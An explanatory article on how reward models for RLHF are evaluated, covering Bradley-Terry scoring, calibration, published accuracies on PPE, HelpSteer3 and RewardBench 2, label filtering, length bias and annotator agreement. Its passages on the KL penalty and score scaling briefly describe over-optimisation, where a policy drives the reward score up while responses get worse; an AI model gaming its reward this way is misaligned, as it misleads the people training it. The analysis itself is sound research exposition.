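# Reward-model accuracy on human preference data: what the number means, what limits it, and whether it is enough

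## What does a reward model's accuracy measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like that response. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They then use the number as the training signal for a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of it in 2022.

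The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from its training, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response a person chose. Guessing would get 50 percent, and reported accuracies on human data are mostly between 65 and 75 percent. Whether that is too low for a component that steers the training of a whole system depends on where the comparisons come from and what the percentage leaves out.

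### Collecting a preference pair

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that somebody preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. For a separate dataset on harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

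OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) got more pairs from each labelling task by having labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Pairs from one ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

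Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that a preference label is relative: the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. People also choose responses with errors they haven't checked for. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. On such a pair, a reward model that gave the higher score to the response without the dead link would count as mistaken. Accuracy therefore measures how often the reward model agrees with the recorded choices, and it is evidence about quality only to the extent that those choices are.

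### From comparisons to scores

The step from choices to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network more naturally produces numbers that can be negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his RLHF course, writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

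P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

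To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and fit it with an output layer that produces one number, read off at the end of the response. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Compared with equal scores, a confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than an equally confident correct ranking lowers it.

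*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which this formula holds. Every response has a fixed utility, and each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias. The annotator always picks the response that looks better to them, and the difference between their biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, each annotator would make the same choice every time, and a prediction of 73 percent means that 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. But the same formula also follows from fixed scores and a random element in each comparison, so we can't tell from a good fit which explanation is right. If the difference in biases follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927, which gives slightly different probabilities for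 the same gap in utility.

Sun and colleagues also point out that reward-modelling data are sparse. Bradley-Terry scores work well for chatbot leaderboards, where a public arena had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate its strength from wins and losses alone, so the network has to infer the score from the text, using whatever features were associated with winning in other pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore the natural test.

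### Where the scores go

In RLHF the language model under training, the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. If nothing held the policy back, it could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model had no training data and its scores were unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

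total reward = reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the model it started as. It starts at zero, and β determines how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses gets worse. The penalty's effect varies between projects. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 with divergences typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it.

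A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which developers sample n responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Anthropic's team collected part of its data from a system like this, most often with n = 16. They called it rejection sampling, but Lambert reserves that term for when developers also fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring responses.

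Researchers measure how often a reward model correctly guesses which of two responses a person picked, because the test takes little compute and needs no reinforcement learning run. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Neither use of the model consists of making such guesses.

### Counting correct rankings

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as preferred. Here are five pairs with invented scores.

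| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Gap | Ranked as the label? | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | yes | 88% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | 55% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes | 73% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | no | 38% | 0.97 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.7 | 1.5 | yes | 82% | 0.20 |

Four of the five rankings match, so the accuracy is 80 percent. Pair 2, where the scores are almost equal, counts as much as pair 1. The miss on pair 4 would count the same whether the gap were −0.01 or −50.

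Multiplying every score by ten keeps the order within each pair, so accuracy is still 80 percent, but the implied probabilities become far too extreme. The gap on pair 4 is now −5, which implies that fewer than one person in a hundred would make the choice that somebody in fact made. Log loss, the average of the last column, rises from 0.44 to 1.03, which is much worse than the 0.69 a model would get by scoring all responses equally.

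The scale of a reward model's scores can affect reinforcement learning even when the ranking of responses stays the same. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since the aim is to find good ones. That is correct for best-of-n, where multiplying the scores by ten changes no selection. But reinforcement learning maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, so multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient, β, by ten. If the top of the scale were stretched without changing the order, a policy could do better by producing many mediocre responses and an occasional excellent one. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore lead to different policies.

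An LLM judge is another kind of predictor. It is a language model that is given the prompt and both responses and asked in words which response is better. Under one widely used instruction, the judge gives an explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Evaluators can compute preference accuracy for these judges as they do for reward models, once they decide how to count ties. But they can't compute log loss from a verdict alone, because it doesn't include a score gap.

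### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if people's preferences match the probabilities its scores imply. For example, if the scores imply that people will prefer A in 73 percent of a group of pairs, people should do so in about 73 percent of them. Bai and colleagues tested this by plotting accuracy on held-out pairs against the gap between the higher and lower scores, along with the curve that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 1 / (1 + e^−gap). They held out 35 percent of their data for this test instead of the usual 5 percent, to get better statistics.

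The reward model for helpfulness alone followed the curve very closely. The one for both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning its rankings were right a little more often than its score gaps implied. The Bradley-Terry form therefore fit crowdworkers' choices well, which was not guaranteed. This fit lets score gaps be read as preference rates. If training raises a policy's typical score by one point, people should prefer the new responses to the old ones about 73 percent of the time.

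The authors apply that reading only to scores within the range they tested and to responses like those in the training data. Calibration got worse at high scores, where they had little data. This limit matters for reinforcement learning because it produces responses with high scores.

A reward model can also be well calibrated but useless. If it gave every response the same score, it would predict 50 percent for each pair and be right about that. A useful model produces score gaps that are both large and reliable. When the gaps are reliable, they also predict the model's accuracy. For the five pairs in the table, the model's probabilities for the response it ranks first are 88, 55, 73, 62 and 82 percent. These average 72 percent, so the expected accuracy over many similar pairs is about 72 percent (the 80 percent was luck). A model can therefore have an accuracy near 70 percent even if all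 its probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration doesn't show why a given prediction is 60 percent. Perhaps people really do split 60 to 40 over those two responses, or perhaps nearly everyone would agree and the model has missed the reason.

### Choices that move the number before any modelling

Reported accuracy varies partly because of how preferences are recorded and filtered, most clearly when the two answers are close. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, on which annotators can declare a tie, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used, which has no tie option. Bai and colleagues then discarded all pairs on which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, and treated the rest as equal, however strong the preference. Suppose that a model is right on 75 percent of clear pairs and 50 percent of near-ties, and that near-ties make up a fifth of the data. Dropping the near-ties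 raises its accuracy from 70 to 75 percent with no change to the model.

Accuracy also depends on how many people judged each pair of responses. In Anthropic's data, each label is the choice of the one worker who held the conversation. Other datasets have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice, which evens out individual quirks. If each judge has a 75 percent chance of favouring the same response, a predictor that always picks that response will match 75 percent of single labels but 84 percent of majority labels from three judges. A nine-point gap between a paper that tests on single labels and one that tests on majority labels could therefore come entirely from the labelling method.

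The last choice is who labels the test set. A reward model can pick up the habits of the annotators who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on labellers who had contributed training data and 69.6 percent on those who had not. The drop is modest, so most of what the model learned evidently carried over to new people. But all the labellers were contractors from the same vendors, following the same instructions, and the wider public might differ from them more. Few datasets draw on many annotators. At one stage, about 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's comparisons. With so few annotators, a random split will put the same people in both the training and test sets.

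### Agreement with and without chance

Preference accuracy invites comparison with the rate at which people agree with one another, and papers report that rate on more than one scale. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that this figure can overstate reliability because some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

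kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, and each chooses the left-hand response half the time. If they chose at random, they would both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50 percent. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader could easily mistake a kappa of 0.46 in one paper for much worse agreement than 73 percent in another, although the two figures can describe the same behaviour.

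The conversion from agreement to kappa depends on how balanced the labels are. If both annotators chose the left-hand response 80 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and the same 73 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. Shuffling which response appears on which side keeps preference data close to balanced, unless the annotators favour a side. A tie button also matters, because it adds a third category. James describes an older coefficient, S, which assumes that annotators use all categories equally often. For 73 percent agreement, S is 0.46 with two categories, the same as kappa with balanced labels, and about 0.60 with three. For other study designs, Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, and Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing judgements.

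Reward-model papers almost always report accuracy as a raw percentage, so the comparable human figure is raw agreement on the same pairs. On the chance-corrected scale, 70 percent accuracy on balanced labels is 0.40.

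## What accuracies have been reported, and why do they differ so much?

Most published accuracies on human labels are within a few points of the 65 to 75 percent range, but some are barely above 50 percent and others reach 80. Among recent LLM judges, accuracy varies more with the test set than with the model. For example, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized, openly available model, matched the label on 65 percent of pairs in one test set, 74 percent in another and 88 percent in a third.

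### Published scores from 2022 to 2026

The early figures come from developers who tested reward models on their own annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reward models behind OpenAI's InstructGPT fell from 72.4 percent (± 0.4 points) to 69.6 percent (± 0.9 points) on new labellers. That drop is about twice the two margins of error combined. They held out each of five groups of labellers in turn, so the drop does not depend on one unusual group.

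Meta reported lower figures a year later in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of chat models. Meta trained one reward model for them on helpfulness and another on safety. The helpfulness model was right 63.2 percent of the time, and the safety model 64.5 percent, on held-out comparisons by Meta's own annotators.

These numbers are hard to compare because each company used private data. Public test sets, or benchmarks, let researchers run many models on the same pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human-preference part consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which NVIDIA paid annotators to build. In a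 third, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones, so the labels mostly record correctness rather than preference.

The table below gives scores on all of these sets. Many come from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same LLM judges on all three benchmarks. The highest PPE scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Years are those of publication.

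| Test set | Who labelled it | Model | Year | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI comparisons, familiar labellers | OpenAI's contractors | InstructGPT reward models | 2022 | 72.4 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| OpenAI comparisons, new labellers | OpenAI's contractors | InstructGPT reward models | 2022 | 69.6 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Meta helpfulness | Meta's annotators | Llama 2 helpfulness reward model | 2023 | 63.2 | Touvron and colleagues |
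| Meta safety | Meta's annotators | Llama 2 safety reward model | 2023 | 64.5 | Touvron and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Rule: pick the longer response | 2024 | 59.8 | Frick and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 2024 | 66.6 | Frick and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Several LLM judges combined | 2024 | 68.6 | Frick and colleagues |
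| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 2025 | 77.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | The same, 40M version | 2025 | 79.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Qwen3-14B (LLM judge) | 2026 | 65.2 | Lai and colleagues |
| PPE human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 2026 | 69.8 | Lai and colleagues |
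| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators, three to five per pair | Qwen3-14B (LLM judge) | 2026 | 74.1 | Lai and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators, three to five per pair | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking (LLM judge) | 2026 | 79.9 | Lai and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, recast as pairs | Programs, LLMs and manual checks | Qwen3-14B (LLM judge) | 2026 | 87.9 | Lai and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, recast as pairs | Programs, LLMs and manual checks | GPT-5-chat (LLM judge) | 2026 | 93.4 | Lai and colleagues |

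Some scores on human labels exceed 75 percent. On HelpSteer3, the nine large general-purpose models that Lai and colleagues used as judges scored between 75.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 79.9 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering). On PPE, none of their judges reached 70 percent, and only the two Skywork reward models scored above 75.

PPE has 16,038 pairs, so the standard error of a score near 70 percent is only about 0.4 points, or a little more once ties are dropped. How a team runs a model can change its score by more than that. Frick and colleagues tried two standard sets of instructions for LLM judges, and GPT-4o mini scored 66.5 percent with one and 62.8 with the other. An older Skywork reward model, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 56.6 percent on PPE in their paper and 60.3 in the one by Liu and colleagues. A gap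 of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### The two scores near 80 percent on Arena votes

Skywork AI got its high PPE scores by concentrating on training data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to remove or correct the bad labels. Human annotators checked a small share of the pairs, using search engines and LLMs when needed. LLMs then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models trained on the results helped to filter the rest. About 26 million pairs remained. A reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), built from a Llama 3.1 model and trained on these pairs, scored 77.3 percent. The experimental 40M version was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and scored 79.8 percent.

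The starting model made a surprisingly large difference. The team trained another reward model of the same size on the same 26 million pairs, but started from Qwen3-8B instead of Llama. It scored 70.6 percent on PPE, and everything else in the comparison except the Llama-based model scored lower. The Llama-based model beat the Qwen-based one on all seven benchmarks in the paper, by 3 to 10 points.

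Two things could explain why a reward model does so much better than the LLM judges on these votes. Training on choices by similar people could teach it their particular tastes, which a judge working from general instructions cannot learn. It may also have seen some of the test pairs in training. PPE has been public since October 2024, the Skywork training data come from public collections, and Frick and colleagues called leakage "a very real possibility" for their benchmark. They point out that anyone with access to the platform can collect a new set of votes. Testing the Skywork models on votes cast after their release in July 2025 would show whether their scores hold up on pairs that could not have been in the training data.

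### How builders made the three test sets

All the judges that Lai and colleagues tested scored lowest on PPE, higher on HelpSteer3 and highest on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-14B got 65.2, 74.1 and 87.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, a stronger model, got 69.2, 78.4 and 91.6 percent. The best and worst models are 7 to 11 points apart on any one set, while Qwen3-14B's scores differ by 23 points across the three sets.

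PPE's pairs come from ordinary use of Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. Frick and colleagues took 50,000 of these comparisons, balanced so that 20 selected models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept a sample of 16,038. They left ties out of the accuracy calculation. The votes come from 6,120 people, fewer than three each on average. Each pair has only one vote, so other votes can't offset a hasty or unusual choice. They also favoured strong models that had already been through RLHF, because they expected pairs between such models to be harder to predict.

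For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair independently. More than 6,400 annotators took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. The rating scale had six points, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and no tie option. Annotators justified each rating in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use an LLM. The responses came from 17 models, some with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion, so many pairs probably matched a strong model against a weak one.

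The team then dropped any pair for which an annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The label is the average of the three ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number. The remaining ratings agree very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the team had already removed most of the disagreement before calculating it.

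A made-up example shows how much filtering can raise accuracy. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer the same response on half the pairs (the clear ones), and only 60 percent do on the other half (the contested ones). A predictor that always picks the more popular response will match 75 percent of single votes. If three people judge every pair and only the pairs on which all three agree are kept, about 73 percent of the clear pairs remain, but only 28 percent of the contested ones. On the remaining pairs, the same predictor matches nearly every label on the clear pairs and 77 percent on the contested ones, or 94 percent overall. The HelpSteer3 rule is much milder. It keeps a pair even when one person slightly prefers the first response and another slightly prefers the second, so it must raise accuracy by less.

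Careful annotators, several ratings per pair, unequal models and filtering would all tend to make HelpSteer3 easier to predict than PPE, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes to the nine-point gap. Training on the annotators' preferences seems to explain little of it, because Qwen3-14B had no special training on HelpSteer3 for this test. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge on data that included HelpSteer3's training pairs, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose only from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, or to 76.3 percent when they also rewarded it for giving sound reasons.

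RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and Malik and colleagues established the right answers differently in each. In the domain for precise instructions, a program checks whether a response obeys a constraint such as avoiding a certain letter. For mathematics, the team took the majority answer across many responses as a first guess, then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, two LLMs separately judged whether each response was accurate, and the team kept only the responses on which the LLMs agreed. For the Focus domain, an LLM slightly rewrote each prompt, and responses to the rewritten prompt served as the off-topic wrong answers.

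The 87.9 percent for Qwen3-14B comes from a modified version of RewardBench 2. In most of the official test, a model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25 percent. Lai and colleagues split each question into three pairs, each matching the right response with one of the wrong ones. They also dropped the Ties domain, whose questions have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model that ranks the right response above two of the three wrong ones gets no credit in the official version but scores two out of three on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.5 percent officially and 90.1 percent on the pairs. Dropping Ties does not explain the difference, since its official results without that domain, weighted by number of prompts, average only about 80 percent. The best official score in Malik and colleagues' table was 84.1 percent, for the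 same Skywork model that scored 77.3 percent on PPE.

### Why pairs with a correct answer usually score higher

When two responses differ mainly in tone or level of detail, the label depends on who happened to vote. Even a predictor that always picked the more popular response would be wrong whenever the voter was in the minority. If one response breaks a rule that a program can check, the label doesn't depend on who assigns it, so a perfect predictor could score 100 percent.

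Such test sets also use wrong answers that are clearly wrong. In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, where the wrong responses answer a different prompt, the leading Skywork model scored 98.4 percent. The benchmark also excludes factual responses on which its two screening LLMs disagreed. This may make it even easier for LLM judges, since it probably lacks many of the cases they find hardest.

But a correct answer helps a predictor only if the predictor can recognise it. PPE has a second part, separate from the votes, that tests this. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from a single LLM on questions with checkable answers, and removed most prompts on which nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong. They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones. Because the same LLM wrote both, style reveals little about which is correct, and picking the longer response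 was right only 46 percent of the time. Athene-RM-70B, the best performer, averaged 69 percent, not much above its 66.6 percent on the votes. It scored 79 percent on competition mathematics but 59 percent on graduate-level science questions.

Since then, models have become much better at checking answers. On JudgeBench, another benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 59.8 percent and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering, at 86.2 percent in its strongest setting. Models have not improved in the same way at predicting Arena votes. GPT-4o matched 67.7 percent of PPE's votes in 2024. When Lai and colleagues tested GPT-5, its chat version matched 66.6 percent and its thinking version 64.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 but lower on PPE, with 62.7 percent compared to 69.8. Different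 instructions to the judges could explain a difference of a point or two between the studies, but not the gap between the two Gemini models, which the same team tested.

A plausible reason is that a judge that checks facts more carefully will more often disagree with voters who missed an error. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links, so a judge that correctly rejected those responses would have scored lower against their labels. The judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could do better, but the Gemini result shows that a more capable model does not always predict votes more accurately.

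The contrast also appears within PPE's votes. GPT-4o matched 72.6 percent of the votes on mathematics prompts, five points above its overall score, while the smaller reward model Athene-RM-8B did slightly worse on mathematics than overall. Voters presumably tend to prefer correct solutions, so a model that can tell which solution is correct can predict their choices more easily.

### Clear preferences and near-ties

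A test set labelled entirely by people also contains easy and hard pairs. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred their chosen response, so Touvron and colleagues could calculate accuracy separately for each strength. The first two columns of figures below give their results. The last two describe two invented test sets with different mixtures of pairs.

| Strength of preference | Helpfulness model, accuracy (%) | Safety model, accuracy (%) | Share of set A | Share of set B |
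|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 | 40% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 | 10% | 40% |

On set A the helpfulness model would average

0.4 × 80.7 + 0.3 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 54.7 = 70.2 percent.

On set B it would average

0.1 × 80.7 + 0.2 × 67.5 + 0.3 × 60.9 + 0.4 × 54.7 = 61.7 percent.

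The same model produces both figures, but one is in the middle of the familiar range and the other is below it. Removing the weakest preferences from set B, as Anthropic did with its own data, would raise the average to 66.4 percent. The safety model would score 79.3 percent on set A and 66.5 percent on set B. Its reported average of 64.5 percent is lower than either, so Meta's safety test probably had an even larger share of close pairs than set B.

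For this reason, the low averages for Llama 2 do not show that Meta's reward models were worse than OpenAI's. An unsure annotator may choose almost at random, and no reward model can predict that. The model may also miss small differences that a careful reader would notice. Accuracy by strength of preference cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that most errors need not come from pairs with an obvious winner.

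The mixture can depend on the company that recruits the annotators. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings most often fell near "better" for one response or the other. Another company, Translated, managed the annotators for languages other than English, and their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so different models answered them about equally well.

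### Length and formatting

Always picking the longer response matches 59.8 percent of PPE's votes, slightly more than the 59.3 percent matched by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Part of any score on PPE can therefore come from favouring length.

Frick and colleagues also measured accuracy on just the pairs where the voter preferred the shorter response. Their best combination of LLM judges matched only 55.3 percent of these votes, compared with 68.6 percent overall. The reward model Starling-RM-34B matched 39.2 percent, well below chance. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did best on these pairs, with 62.7 percent, despite its poor overall result. The ranking of reward models would have looked quite different if more of Arena's visitors had preferred short answers.

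The RM-Bench benchmark isolates the effect of style on accuracy. Each wrong response is made by introducing a mistake into a correct one, and both are then varied in length and formatting. In the easy condition the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the hard condition the wrong one is. Liu and colleagues report that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large reward model from 2024, was 92.1 percent accurate in the easy condition and 54.0 percent in the hard one. The older Skywork reward model based on Gemma fell from 88.9 to 42.1 percent, so it chose the wrong response more than half the time in the hard condition.

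Such cues can also enter a test set by accident. In the original RewardBench, correct solutions to mathematics problems put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it under a heading. Wang and colleagues say this pattern could bias the results. They also note that GPT-4 determined some of the other labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 percent on RewardBench and 52.3 percent on PPE's votes.

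## How often do people agree with each other, and why do they disagree?

In OpenAI's best-known studies, two people who separately judge the same pair of AI responses choose the same one about 73 percent of the time. When they disagree, the two responses may be about equally good, one person may have read carelessly, the prompt may allow two readings, or the two people may want different things. More care or more judges can remove some of this disagreement, but they can't remove a lasting difference in taste.

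### Measured agreement

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports unusually detailed figures from an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and two summaries and said which summary was better, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. During paid training, the labellers saw the researchers' choices and reasons for some pairs. They could also ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the lowest performers. The agreement rate leaves out pairs on which either judge had no preference, which probably makes it higher than if everyone had been forced to choose.

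On pairs of summaries written by one small model, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that labellers applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient on the easiest. That range reflects both the labeller's skill and the pair's difficulty. The researchers agreed with each other about 65 to 80 percent of the time, which gives a better idea of the effect of difficulty alone. The hardest pairs were two summaries from a single model trained with reinforcement learning. The easiest pairs compared a summary from a model without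 that training with one written by the Reddit user.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers judged responses to a much wider range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time (± 1.5), while a second group, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3 percent of the time (± 1.3). Only the first group had passed a screening test for spotting harmful responses and for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. It isn't clear why the unscreened group agreed more often, but high agreement doesn't prove that labellers are good, since two people can agree because both missed the same error.

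| Material | Who judged | Agreement (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, whole training set | Two labellers | 72 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, small model | Labeller and researcher | 77 ± 2 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, small model | Two researchers | 73 ± 4 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, small model | Two labellers | 68.6 ± 1.7 | Stiennon and colleagues |
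| Reddit summaries, larger model | Two labellers | 70.8 ± 2.6 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, larger model after RLHF | Two labellers | 60.4 ± 5.9 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| News summaries, larger model | Two labellers | 66.9 ± 4.3 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Responses to general requests | Two training labellers | 72.6 ± 1.5 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Responses to general requests | Two held-out labellers | 77.3 ± 1.3 | Ouyang and colleagues |

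In some newer datasets, several people judge every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual judgements behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been published only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between each annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference.

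"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. On 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator thought one response was significantly better while at least one other thought the same of the other response.

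The 39 percent divergence is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 73 percent agreement, because four people have more chances to disagree than two. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response 84 percent of the time. Any two will then agree on 73 percent of response pairs, but all four will agree on only half.

Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, far below HelpSteer3's 0.89. Much of the gap probably arises because HelpSteer3's builders filtered out some judgements, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept them all.

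People agree more when a comparison has a right answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 comparisons that the researchers considered objectively decidable, choosing from four labels, including two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label on 70 of the 100, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. By comparison, if any two of three people agree on 73 percent of ordinary two-way choices, all three will agree on about 60 percent, and kappa will be about 0.46 if both labels are equally common.

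### Close calls

Stiennon and colleagues print a pair of summaries that split seven labellers four to three. Both summarise a Reddit post by a woman who dreads shopping for her wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will start crying in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming with her. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post, but the woman never explicitly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other summary mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story.

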